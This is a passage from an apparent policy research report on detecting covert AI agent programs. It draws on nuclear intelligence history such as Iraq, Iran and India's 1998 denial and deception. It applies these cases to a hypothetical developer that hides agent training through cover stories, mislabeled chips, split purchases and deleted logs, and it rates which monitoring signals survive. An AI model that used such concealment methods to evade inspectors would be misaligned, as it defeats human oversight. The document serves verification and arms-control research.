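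| Syria's Al Kibar reactor | About 2001 | 2005–06 | Spring 2007 | Photographs taken inside | Found it when it was nearly finished |
| North Korean uranium enrichment | 1990s | Late 1990s | 2002 for the purchases, 2010 for a working plant | Purchases, then a visit at North Korea's invitation | Knew of the effort but missed the plant |

The detection lag, the time from a program's start until verifiers are confident enough to act, was between six and nine years for Fordow, Al Kibar and Iraq's hidden program.

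### The Soviet test of 1949

American analysts knew that the Soviet Union wanted an atomic bomb and were trying to predict when it would have one. In July 1948, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman that the Soviets could have a bomb by mid-1950, which was remotely possible, but that mid-1953 was the most probable date, according to declassified documents collected by Burr (2009). An estimate by several agencies in July 1949 reached the same conclusion. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb six weeks later, on August 29.

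On September 3, 1949, filters on an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust. This was the 112th alert from the Air Force's new detection system, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the first 111. An analyst who went only by that record would have dismissed the alert, but the Air Force sent up more planes. The British made their own flights, and the Navy tested rainwater in Alaska and Washington. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and a private contractor analyzed the dust separately, and both found fresh products of nuclear fission. Truman announced the Soviet atomic test on September 23, less than four weeks after it took place.

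Three days before the United States announced in 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, a CIA office was still repeating that mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Its analysts had also failed to consider reports from the CIA's own agents about a plant in Soviet-occupied Germany that made distilled calcium, which is used in producing uranium metal. In *The Nuclear Spies*, as Jackson summarizes it in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton attributes the failure to a lack of central control. During the Second World War, by contrast, a single general had run the successful effort to track the German bomb project.

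The Air Force did better because it did not wait for the analysts. In 1947 it was given the job of detecting foreign nuclear tests, and by the spring of 1949 it was flying routine patrols, four years before the date the CIA thought most likely for the first Soviet bomb. If it had planned its patrols around that forecast, it might not have been flying them yet.

### Iraq before 1991: a program missed

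Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began enriching uranium in secret. It relied mainly on calutrons, machines that use large magnets to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. The United States had used calutrons for its first bomb and abandoned them soon after as wasteful. Western agencies were watching for purchases of parts for centrifuges, the modern method. Iraq was also working on centrifuges, but its calutrons needed few parts covered by export controls.

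Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbade it to build nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research center about twice a year, checked the declared nuclear fuel and found it in order. Iraqi engineers were developing calutrons elsewhere on the same site. The inspectors had no practical way to look for anything Iraq had not declared.

When American planes began bombing Iraq in January 1991, their target list contained two nuclear sites. After the war, inspectors found more than 20. An Iraqi engineer who had defected described the calutrons, machines used to enrich uranium, and satellite images showed crews moving large round objects. In June, inspectors chased a convoy of trucks and photographed the cargo while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program in July.

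In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had also tried to make a bomb quickly out of reactor fuel that the IAEA was supposed to be monitoring. Kamel told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons after the war. American and British officials later cited his defection as evidence of how much Iraq could hide, but seldom mentioned that he had said the weapons were destroyed.

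### Iraq in 2002 and 2003: a program imagined

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and their search organization, the Iraq Survey Group, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear program. A US commission chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the intelligence community was "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments", as quoted by the Arms Control Association.

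In Iraq, each of the signals that had worked elsewhere misled analysts. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought, correctly, that the tubes were better suited to artillery rockets, which Iraq already made from tubes of the same size.

In 2002, analysts saw more trucks in satellite images of suspected chemical weapons sites and took this as a sign of renewed activity. But the commission found that American satellites were also photographing the sites more often, so analysts would have seen more trucks even if the traffic had not changed.

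The most damaging human source was Curveball, whose real name was Rafid al-Janabi. He was an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and claimed to have worked on biological weapons laboratories mounted on trucks. The German intelligence service questioned him and sent about a hundred reports to the American Defense Intelligence Agency, but did not let the Americans interview him. The 2002 estimate relied almost entirely on him for its claims about mobile laboratories. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claims to the United Nations in February 2003.

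The WMD Commission found that the Defense Intelligence Agency's human-source service had not tried to check whether Curveball was reliable. Analysts had also played down signs that he was unstable. Cirincione (2005), a nuclear policy specialist, points to a passage in the commission's report about two CIA analysts who questioned Curveball's reliability and then lost their positions for "causing waves". The CIA withdrew his reports in 2004, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up. The Sunday Times had checked Vanunu's account of Dimona far more carefully.

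The agencies' worst habit was to keep an old conclusion and fit new evidence to it. According to RFE/RL, Silberman said that they had relied on assumptions dating from the 1991 Gulf War. If inspectors found nothing at a suspected site, analysts could conclude that Iraq had hidden the evidence well.

A search that finds nothing should reduce suspicion, even if the suspect is good at hiding things. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that a country has a program, and that a search would miss a real program half the time. If the search finds nothing, the analyst should be only 67 percent sure, and after a second independent search finds nothing, only 50 percent. United Nations inspectors carried out hundreds of inspections in Iraq between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no sign of a revived program. These inspections could not have settled the question, because they were not fully independent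 and might all have missed the same well-hidden site, but they should have reduced the agencies' confidence.

The agencies' evidence supported no more than "we don't know". Their defenders asked the commission how anyone could have concluded that Saddam had no such weapons, since he had used chemical weapons and had deceived and obstructed inspectors. That is a fair objection to expecting a firm "no", but the commission did not blame the agencies merely for getting the answer wrong. Iraq also had a motive for appearing guilty, since Saddam's government deliberately kept its capabilities unclear to deter Iran, according to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, Alex Bollfrass's comparison of three countries' intelligence agencies.

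In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler reached similar conclusions in July 2004. It reported that checks after the war had cast doubt on a high proportion of Britain's human sources. It also found that because analysts had missed so much before 1991, they later overreacted by choosing worst-case estimates, which officials then repeated without the warnings attached to them. Iraq had stopped making the weapons by then, but the agencies still judged it by its earlier success at hiding them.

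### Iran, Syria and North Korea

Iran bought centrifuge designs in 1987 from the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, and began building a plant at Natanz around 2000. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group publicly revealed the site but misidentified it as a fuel factory. Western agencies probably already knew about the site. Independent analysts used commercial satellite images to identify it as an enrichment plant, and IAEA inspectors saw the first centrifuges there in February 2003.

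The Fordow plant was harder to find because it is inside a mountain. Construction began as early as 2002, and Iran meant the plant to make weapon-grade uranium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that studied Iranian documents Israel took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. The United States, Britain and France revealed the plant in September 2009, days after Iran had told the IAEA about it.

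The same documents give a rare chance to check how much the agencies had missed. Albright and Burkhard's *Unknown Amad Sites, Prior to the Nuclear Archive Seizure* lists 20 main sites of Amad, Iran's weapons program at the time.

| What outsiders knew before 2018 | Sites |
|---|---|
| Nothing of the site's existence or role in the program | 9 |
| That the site existed, but not where | 3 |
| The location and some of the activities | 7 |
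| Not described in the documents | 1 |

Two of the nine were tunnel complexes that had been visible in commercial satellite images. Analysts had identified one of them, Fordow, as a secret enrichment site, but did not know that Amad had started it. The list covers only sites that Albright and Burkhard consider important, and outsiders can't be certain what Western agencies kept to themselves. Even so, agencies that had watched Iran closely for years seem to have missed about half the sites.

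American analysts heard of a joint project between Syria and North Korea, then searched satellite images until they found an unexplained building at Al Kibar in eastern Syria. Older images showed that construction had begun around 2001. In the spring of 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside the building, which resembled North Korea's reactor, and in September it bombed the site.

American officials said afterwards that they had high confidence that the building at Al Kibar was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how chips could help enforce AI agreements, cites Al Kibar as a precedent for intelligence agencies finding sites for the IAEA to investigate. But the Americans did not brief the IAEA until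 April 2008, so its inspectors could examine only what was left.

North Korea also bought enrichment technology from Khan's network, and American agencies concluded in 2002 that it was building an enrichment plant. In 2003 Egyptian authorities stopped a shipment of German aluminum tubes that matched a centrifuge's outer casing. These tubes were better evidence than Iraq's had been because they fit what was known about Khan's sales. Yet by 2007 American officials were less confident that North Korea was still pursuing large-scale production. In November 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, its best-known and most closely watched nuclear site. Hecker was astonished by the plant, which no government had previously announced.

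Across these cases, purchases often revealed a country's interest in a technology but could not reliably show what the goods were for. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* reports that a two-year pilot with C4ADS found traces of such purchases in public trade data, which would make these searches cheaper. Satellite images were most useful after someone had told analysts where to look. People inside the program usually revealed what the work was for, as they did with the Soviet biological weapons program. The US National Academies similarly judged in 2005 that human sources were the surest way to find a hidden store of nuclear weapons and that remote sensors were unlikely to find one.

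### How often the estimates were right

The agencies' famous failures are not typical of their work. Bollfrass, writing for the political science site Good Authority, calculated that American and British estimates of Cold War nuclear programs were right well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European services were wrong about half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress were ten times as common as overestimates, which makes the 2002 overestimate of Iraq's program unusual.

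*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. Almost 80 percent of those that could be tested were correct. Accuracy rose from very low in the early assessments to very high in the later ones, which the study attributes to learning from mistakes. Monitors of a new kind of program might therefore need several years to become accurate.

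Other research disagrees about the direction of the errors. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that the political scientist Alexander Montgomery sees Iraq's missing weapons as part of a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. But according to the summary of an early version of Montgomery's study, *Misunderestimation* (2006), the United States overestimated some programs and underestimated others. Part of the disagreement may come from what each researcher counted, because an agency can overestimate how many countries want a bomb and still underestimate how quickly a particular country is building one.

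Whether British assessments of India were accurate depends on how they are scored. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India exploded its first device five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct. The committee had also promised ministers six months' warning of a test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full-scale underground one. Ministers got no warning of the 1974 test, although the committee had said that India could prepare a simple demonstration in secret.

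High overall accuracy can also hide poor detection. For example, if eight of 100 estimates concerned countries that were building a bomb, an analyst who always answered "no" would be right 92 percent of the time and miss every program. Bollfrass's article doesn't report how many of the correct estimates were easy "no" answers like these.

None of these studies measures the detection lag. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* gives construction dates for 253 plants and marks those that a state may have built in secret, but a researcher would still have to add the date on which a foreign agency first learned of each plant.

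Bollfrass also found that agencies judged large programs less accurately than small ones, and programs that relied heavily on imports less accurately than self-sufficient ones. The second result is surprising because imports should leave more records. Agencies were more accurate where the IAEA had stricter inspection rights, even though inspectors checked only declared sites. He also compared assessments of India and Argentina and found that more information about a country's intentions did not in itself improve accuracy.

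### Programs that nobody found

Like Grimes's list of exposed secrets, the record of secret weapons programs leaves out those that nobody discovered. If ten states had hidden programs and outsiders found six, historians would know about the six successes but not the four failures. Average detection lags calculated from this record are too short for the same reason.

Baker gives reasons to think that few nuclear secrets of this kind remain. A bomb deters enemies only if they know or suspect that it exists, so most states that build one have a motive to reveal it. New leaders may also disclose what their predecessors hid. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them as apartheid was ending and announced this in 1993. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, only South Africa and Israel were slow to say so.

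Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states. That is about 4 percent of such members over half a century, and it is probably the closest thing to a base rate for states secretly breaking a major technology treaty. The strongest version of each type of inspection system has no known major failure, but Baker notes that these systems have faced few known attempts at serious violations. The IAEA's stronger inspection powers, available since the late 1990s, are almost untested against secret plants.

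The reasons for expecting few unknown nuclear programs don't apply to AI agents. A company that uses hidden agents to write software or trade shares benefits without telling anyone. It never has to test anything that other countries' sensors could detect. The share of covert agent programs that nobody discovers could therefore be much higher.

### A race between hiding and finding

Past detection rates may also be a poor guide to the future if concealment improves faster than detection. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model this race for nuclear weapons. They give concealment technology a score of 20 and detection technology a score of 50. Concealment improves continuously, partly because commercial AI can replace scarce experts, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. The chance of detecting a program depends on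 the gap between the scores:

Pr(detection) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4 × gap))

In the model, the gap is the concealment score minus the detection score. Detection finds 98 percent of programs when it is 10 points ahead, 55 percent when the two are level, and about 12 percent when concealment is 10 points ahead. Because the detection rate falls so steeply, the model's results depend mainly on when concealment takes the lead.

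Allison and Herzog assume that some state starts a secret program about once every 20 years. In their slowest scenario, concealment overtakes detection after about six years and three months, leaving 3.7 years of a ten-year period in which detection mostly fails. Multiplying 3.7 by 0.05 programs a year and a 90 percent chance of escaping detection gives an expected 0.17 undetected programs. The probability of at least one is therefore 1 − exp(−0.17), or 16 percent.

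The table gives this ten-year probability for three speeds of progress in concealment. In the third column, governments make three large improvements to detection, in years one, three and six. In the fourth, up to four times as many secret programs start once concealment is far ahead of detection.

| Time for concealment technology to double | Usual detection | Better detection early | More states tempted | Both |
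|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection almost eliminates the risk when concealment improves slowly, but makes little difference when concealment improves very quickly. In the first two columns of the bottom row, concealment is ahead of detection for most of the decade, so the 33 percent risk mostly reflects the assumed number of attempts. With the same number of attempts, the risk would be only 36 percent even if detection never rose above its 10 percent minimum.

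Allison and Herzog call the model a way of structuring the problem, not a forecast, and they chose the starting scores themselves. They support the rate of one attempt every 20 years partly by counting the secret programs that outsiders have uncovered since 1991, so the selection problem affects that rate too. If outsiders had found only half of the programs, the true rate would be twice as high. The model's most useful result is that when concealment is improving fast, making a detection upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling the upgrade's size.

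### How much of this applies to AI

The strongest similarity is that both technologies have a physical bottleneck: a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a large AI program needs chips that very few companies make. Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly one million chips to remain unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Inspectors could also borrow a method from the IAEA. Baker and colleagues suggest checking data centers against their building plans for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. They also point out that tracking chips from owner to owner would work even if a violator spread its training over many small sites.

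The comparison with nuclear programs is weaker for the amount of material or chips needed. The IAEA bases its goals on quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, its estimate of what one weapon requires. Critics think a skilled designer could use a fraction of that, but there is a physical minimum. No minimum is known for training an AI agent, and the number of chips needed to reach a given skill level falls as methods improve.

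An AI agent that a company uses only on its own computers also releases nothing like the radioactive dust that revealed the Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Nothing in nature produces that dust's mixture of fission products, so once several laboratories had identified it, there was no innocent explanation. Scher expects covert AI research to be harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, both because it leaves no such trace and because it requires relatively few chips.

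He proposes that intelligence agencies start with the people and organizations most likely to do forbidden research, using spies and intercepted communications. He also suggests research into better lie detection, for interviews with high-risk researchers and officials likely to know of secret projects. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* similarly proposes watching for AI researchers whose behavior changes suddenly and for companies that might be fronts. Both approaches depend on agencies already knowing whom to suspect. North Korea was already widely suspected, and it still built a plant at its best-known nuclear site without any public warning.

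Iraq's calutrons show that a violator may use an older method than monitors expect. Western agencies missed them while watching for centrifuge parts, because they expected a modern program to enrich uranium with centrifuges. A monitor who watched only for large orders of RL environments could similarly miss a developer that trained its agent on recordings of another company's model.

Analysts who found an undeclared data center would be in much the same position as the Americans were over Al Kibar, confident about what the building was but unsure what it was for. To prove a breach of a ban on agents, they would also need evidence equivalent to Israel's photographs, such as training tasks or logs, which would probably have to come from an insider.

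## How could concealment weaken these signals?

A developer with a covert agent program can hide the traces it leaves, which intelligence analysts call denial, or plant false ones, which they call deception. Larkfield would be practicing denial if it wrote its training tasks in-house so that no seller had a record of them, and deception if it recorded the chips training its agent as being used for "experiments and tests". A developer usually needs both, because gaps in the records raise questions that it can answer only with a false explanation.

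### India's nuclear tests of May 1998

In late 1995 American satellites photographed new activity at Pokhran, the desert site of India's 1974 nuclear test, but the pictures were hard to interpret. In emails that Burr published, American officials puzzled over cables that seemed to change shape from one day to the next. They were worried enough that the ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed a photograph to a senior aide of Prime Minister Narasimha Rao. President Clinton then telephoned Rao to ask about the activity. Rao said it was routine maintenance, according to a book quoted in Live History India's *India's Nuclear Journey*, and India did not test at that time.

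India also learned from the photograph what the Americans were looking for. In March 1998 the Hindu nationalist BJP came to power, having promised in its manifesto to "induct" nuclear weapons, and it secretly prepared a test. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) describes how India concealed the work. To hide the activity, crews worked at night, returned heavy equipment to its usual place by dawn and covered the shafts with netting. Radio messages used code words, and even senior cabinet ministers did not know of the decision. To mislead observers, scientists traveled under false names, supposedly to conferences, and wore uniforms at the site to look like its maintenance staff. Indian diplomats assured the Americans that there would be no surprise tests. Some of them may have believed it, since so few people knew the truth.

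On May 11 India exploded three devices almost simultaneously, and seismic stations recorded the shock. American agencies had given no warning. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) notes that a CIA paper of April 13 had suggested that India's nuclear policy was not about to change.

The CIA's director asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out what had gone wrong. At a June news conference, transcribed by the CIA (1998), a reporter asked how far this was an American failure and how far an Indian success, and Jeremiah answered "About equal." He credited India with an effective denial effort, but said that only one American analyst had been regularly assigned to the task. For his review, he had ten analysts study the old material for about five days, and they could piece together hints that something was going on. The hints were still ambiguous, because similar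 activity had gone on at the site for years.

Jeremiah also blamed a shared assumption that India's leaders would think like Americans and not risk the economic penalties for testing. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) adds that the agencies watched Pokhran regularly but not constantly. The inquiry into the 1974 surprise had already criticized the low priority given to India and poor communication between agencies, so concealment can't be the whole explanation.

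The most famous part of the deception may not have worked, or even happened. Clark, relying on press reports, recounts that India prepared an ordinary missile launch on its east coast and made it look like a test of a longer-range missile, which drew American satellites away from Pokhran. Jeremiah, who had access to the classified record, told reporters he wouldn't give the story much credence.

Pakistan tested its own devices on May 28. According to Nautilus Institute's *Pentagon Spokesman Daily Briefing May 28* (1998), the Pentagon said it had watched the preparations very closely and that Pakistan had practiced no deception. The contrast with India suggests that concealment matters, but it was not the only difference between the two cases. After India's tests everybody expected Pakistan to respond, so the agencies knew where to look and had a reason to keep looking.

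### Which signals would survive

Concealment would damage some signals of a covert agent program much more than others. The judgments in the last column are untested.

| Signal | How a hider could weaken it | What would remain | Strength against a careful hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Make the tasks in-house or split the orders | Old orders; the computing needed to use the tasks | Low |
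| Hiring and publications | Move trusted staff internally; keep publishing on other subjects | Adverts and papers from before the ban | Low |
| Large computing sites | Disguise the building or its power supply | Chip production records, heat, construction | High |
| Small computing sites | Hide the work among declared uses | Detailed logs, if inspectors can see them | Low |
| Released products | Release a different model | Nothing, if the agent never leaves the company | Low, unless the maker sells the agent |
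| Internet and payments | Keep the agent on internal systems | Very little | Low |
| Insiders | Employ fewer people and tell them less | Anyone who knows what the work is for | Moderate to high |

Large computing sites are a robust signal because hiding one trace tends to enlarge another. Wasil and colleagues note that a violator could avoid customs records by using older chips. But by the power figures given earlier, an H100 from 2022 needs three to seven times as much electricity as a 2026 chip for the same work, so the violator would have more electricity use to hide. They also mention that a violator could place a data center inside a power plant to keep its consumption off the public grid, but there are far fewer power plants than commercial buildings, so inspectors would have fewer sites to search.

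Even activities that normally produce a strong physical signal can be too small to detect from outside. India announced two more nuclear explosions on May 13, and according to Burr neither registered on seismic systems outside the country. Small clusters of chips can go undetected in the same way.

### A lawful tool business as cover

Rao could describe the work at Pokhran as maintenance because test sites need maintenance. The equivalent cover for an agent program would be a business that sells lawful AI tools, which needs the same engineers, chips and electricity. Biopreparat's cover as a drug maker worked in the same way.

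A tool business cannot easily explain thousands of long tasks whose results go back into training. Larkfield could say that it was testing its model for excessive autonomy, which would explain why it had the tasks but not how much computing it used on them. At the prices used earlier, training takes about 1,200 chip-hours per task. Suppose that testing takes ten attempts per task and, generously, ten chip-hours per attempt. A test of 1,000 tasks would then need 100,000 chip-hours. Repeating it every month for a year would need 1.2 million, a tenth of the 12 million that Larkfield's hidden program uses.

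Larkfield could attribute the rest to pretraining experiments, which do use many chips, but those experiments wouldn't need a copy of an expense system. So each excuse would fit one record but conflict with another. Training also changes a model's weights, while testing doesn't, so an inspector with copies of the weights from before and after a supposed test could check whether they differed.

All of these contradictions are inside the company, where an outside observer would not see them. A lawful business is therefore better cover than a secret site, whose discovery alone is damaging. But it also gives inspectors more to examine, because a declared company has to let them in.

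### What hiding costs

To stay within the margin of error in its accounts, Larkfield would have to train on 1,400 chips for a year instead of 5,600 for a quarter. If training tasks kept growing more complex at the pace that Halluminate's Jerry Wu estimates, new tasks would be roughly three to four times as complex by the time Larkfield had finished one batch. This delay would matter most if Larkfield were racing other developers, and less if a ban had stopped them.

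A smaller team makes a leak less likely only if it also reduces the total labor, as automation might. If the work takes 200 person-years, a hundred people could finish it in two years and twenty people in ten. At the highest leak rate Grimes found, the chance of exposure is about 5 percent for either team, but the slower team gives inspectors five times as long to notice other evidence.

Maintaining a cover story takes extra people to mislabel the chips, write the false declaration, answer inspectors' questions and give the task writers a reason for their work. If hiding the work of 50 engineers took 20 more people, the expected number of leaks would rise by 40 percent. Those 20 would also be unusually good witnesses, because they would know exactly which statements were false.

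India avoided most of these drawbacks because it had to keep its final preparations secret for less than two months. A company hiding an agent for years would also give up the income from selling it and the chance to test it with customers, though neither loss would matter much to a state.

### The covert project in Plan A

In one branch of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, China accepts these drawbacks and builds a secret data center under a hydroelectric dam, which provides electricity and water for cooling. The project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The declared projects use roughly half of the world's computing stock for AI research, which gives them about 200 times as much computing for research as the hidden project.

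The AI Futures Project expects a hidden project to fall far behind because computing is a main driver of progress. In their summary of a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox also report that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace. The plan also tries to make progress depend more on computing and less on new training methods, since a published method would help hidden projects too.

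Readers of the announcement criticized this part of the argument. One predicted that researchers who could still publish would find a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and wanted restrictions on sharing research. Another asked how restrictions would help if the American and Chinese governments both knew the method, since each could use it in secret and probably hide more computing than private groups could. Astral Codex Ten supports the plan but accepts part of the first criticism, warning that such agreements become impossible once university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system.

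The scenario, for example, has a Chinese company find early signs in 2031 that a model could keep learning on the job, and calls this "a huge gift" to any covert project. The two presidents eventually agree to ban the technique, but by then companies around the world have noticed the results.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, contrasts dangerous AI work with a missile launch, which radar can detect and which each side knows the other can see. Evidence of dangerous AI work would instead go to experts who often disagree. If that is right, a violator needs only to keep the evidence ambiguous enough for the experts to keep arguing, not to hide all of it.

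The agreement might also not last. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's own analysis gives a roughly 48 percent chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. A hidden project could then come into the open, although it would still compete with declared projects that had far more chips.

The expectation that hidden projects would be slow is reassuring about a race toward superintelligence. It is much less reassuring for a rule that bans agents, because even a slow program breaks the rule. The project under the dam has more than 350 times as much computing power as Larkfield's.

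### How checkers can respond

One defense is to compare records that the hider does not control. In the spring of 1998 the BJP's manifesto contradicted Indian diplomats' assurances, but American officials gave the assurances more weight. Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts and people to argue the opposite conclusion, and having the agencies' collection systems alert each other. For Larkfield, an inspector could compare the company's account of its testing with a seller's deliveries, a cloud provider's bills and what an engineer says in private. Ten documents written by Larkfield would count as only one source. Planted evidence is less likely to mislead an analyst who considers that it may have been planted.

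Clark suggests that analysts should suspect deception wherever the other side knows how they collect information, and should start looking for evidence of a plan when a government denies having one. But a denial should barely change anyone's estimate, because honest and dishonest governments both issue denials. Iraq truthfully denied having chemical and biological weapons in 2002, and analysts who treated its denials as suspicious were wrong.

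Checkers also have to decide when to reveal what they know. Jeremiah thought that confronting India had probably prevented a test in 1995–96 but had probably made the 1998 preparations somewhat harder to see. He found that acceptable, because intelligence is useful only if governments act on it, but he advised looking for new indicators after disclosing old ones. If an inspector showed Larkfield that its model was 23 points too good at long tasks, the company might hand over its training logs, but it would also know to release a weaker model next time.

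Hiding evidence can itself be a signal. In 2003 IAEA inspectors asked to take samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran refused for months, and when it agreed that August, the inspectors noticed extensive renovations. The samples still contained highly enriched uranium, and Iran later admitted to having tested centrifuges there. Deleted digital records may leave no such trace, so a missing log might be the only evidence. But companies also delete logs for innocent reasons, such as protecting customers' privacy or saving storage.

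Arms-control treaties deal with this ambiguity by banning interference in advance. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to such a ban in 1972, in the SALT I agreements on missile defenses and offensive missiles. Each side promised not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means the other used to check compliance, and not to impede them through deliberate concealment. Either government could therefore complain about such concealment without proving what was hidden.

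The promise did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, and disputes followed. In 1973 the Soviet Union objected to shelters the United States had put over missile silos during building work. The Americans said the shelters kept out the weather, and later made them smaller.

SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, banned encrypting missile-test data only where this impeded verification. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking this rule but was reluctant to specify which data it needed, because doing so would have revealed what it could intercept. The START treaty of 1991 replaced the vague standard with a requirement that each side broadcast nearly all its test data unencrypted and hand over recordings.

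Wasil and colleagues suggest that commitments like START's could protect satellite monitoring of AI sites. A general ban on concealment inside data centers would run into the problem that SALT II had, because AI companies routinely encrypt and delete data. A usable rule would have to specify which training logs a developer must keep and for how long, and which power meters it may not touch. The rule would not help with undeclared sites, but at Larkfield an inspector could report a missing log as a violation without knowing what it had contained.

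## Which signals could agencies, inspectors and auditors realistically collect?

Requiring developers to keep their training logs helps only if somebody has the right to read them. Four groups might look for a covert agent program: foreign intelligence agencies, inspectors working under an international agreement, national regulators and company-hired auditors, and independent researchers using public data.

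A foreign intelligence agency can photograph sites, intercept messages, follow payments, recruit employees and break into computers without permission. Its main blind spot is what the chips inside a data center are doing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that spying and hacking can give a state a reliable, continuing view of everything a rival computes. They conclude that such methods can catch false declarations but can't verify rules on AI development by themselves. An agency may also keep proof secret because publishing it could expose the source. For example, the American security agencies' advisory on Chinese distillation made specific accusations, but outsiders never saw the records behind them.

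Inspectors under an international agreement have only the powers that states grant them, and no agreement yet grants such powers over AI. The closest model is the IAEA, which has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. Their draft treaty would put inspectors and cameras in declared data centers and station auditors inside selected organizations. These measures would not cover undeclared sites, which the IAEA also missed in Iraq before 1991.

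A national regulator can compel companies, suppliers and banks on its own territory. The US Commerce Department used such powers to put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to a suspected front company. A regulator has little power over foreign firms that do no business in its country, and probably less over its own government's secret projects. Hired auditors see what the client shows them. For example, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only one week of the Hugging Face incident. Scher points to a stronger arrangement, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. These inspectors also see what happens on days the operator would not have chosen to show them.

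Independent researchers can't force anyone to disclose information. Epoch AI traced most of the world's AI chips to their owners but found the buildings that house only 15 percent of them. Anyone can check independent researchers' work, however, so a government could cite it without revealing its own sources.

### What the EU can demand

The European Union probably has the broadest powers over providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of new models to document their training methods, data, computation and energy use. A provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model's training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

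The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand the documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, it can test the model, or appoint experts to do so, and require access to it, including its source code. If a provider refuses or misleads the Commission, it can impose a fine of up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

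If Larkfield sold its tool in Europe, the Commission could ask how the company had trained the model, and could fine it if the answer left out the thousands of office tasks used in training. But the EU AI Act doesn't ban agents, so an honest answer would reveal no offense. The Act also excludes research done before a model reaches the market and work done purely for national security. It may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, so the Commission might have no right to see an agent that Larkfield kept for its own use.

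### Which methods recur

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the methods in eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Two of the proposals, Aguirre's and one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, include no method for finding hidden computing. The table shows how many of the eight include each method. Its last column is a judgment based on the evidence in this and earlier sections.

| Method | Proposals | Evidence that it would find hidden AI work |
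|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 6 | One public test, which missed every site below 10 megawatts |
| Short-notice inspection of suspected sites | 6 | None; no state has used the chemical-weapons version |
| Aircraft and drones | 5 | None; a state can close its airspace |
| Electricity monitoring | 5 | None for hidden sites; needs the utility's cooperation |
| Whistleblower protection | 5 | Strong cases from weapons programs, none from a secret AI program |
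| Spies and interviews | 4 | Mixed record on weapons programs |
| Intercepted signals and hacking | 2 | No public estimate |
| Monitoring researchers' employment | 2 | None |

Satellite images are the most common method for finding hidden sites, but Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to six stronger "layers" of verification. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors whose readings inspectors compare with the declared work. The other three are whistleblower programs, national intelligence and interviews with staff.

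Each layer is meant to verify compliance on its own. Baker and colleagues think the three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, though their value depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are. A determined state could probably evade the technical layers until researchers solve a list of problems, most of which were receiving little or no work in early 2025. The layers are designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and Larkfield's 1,400 chips would be at or below the bottom of that range.

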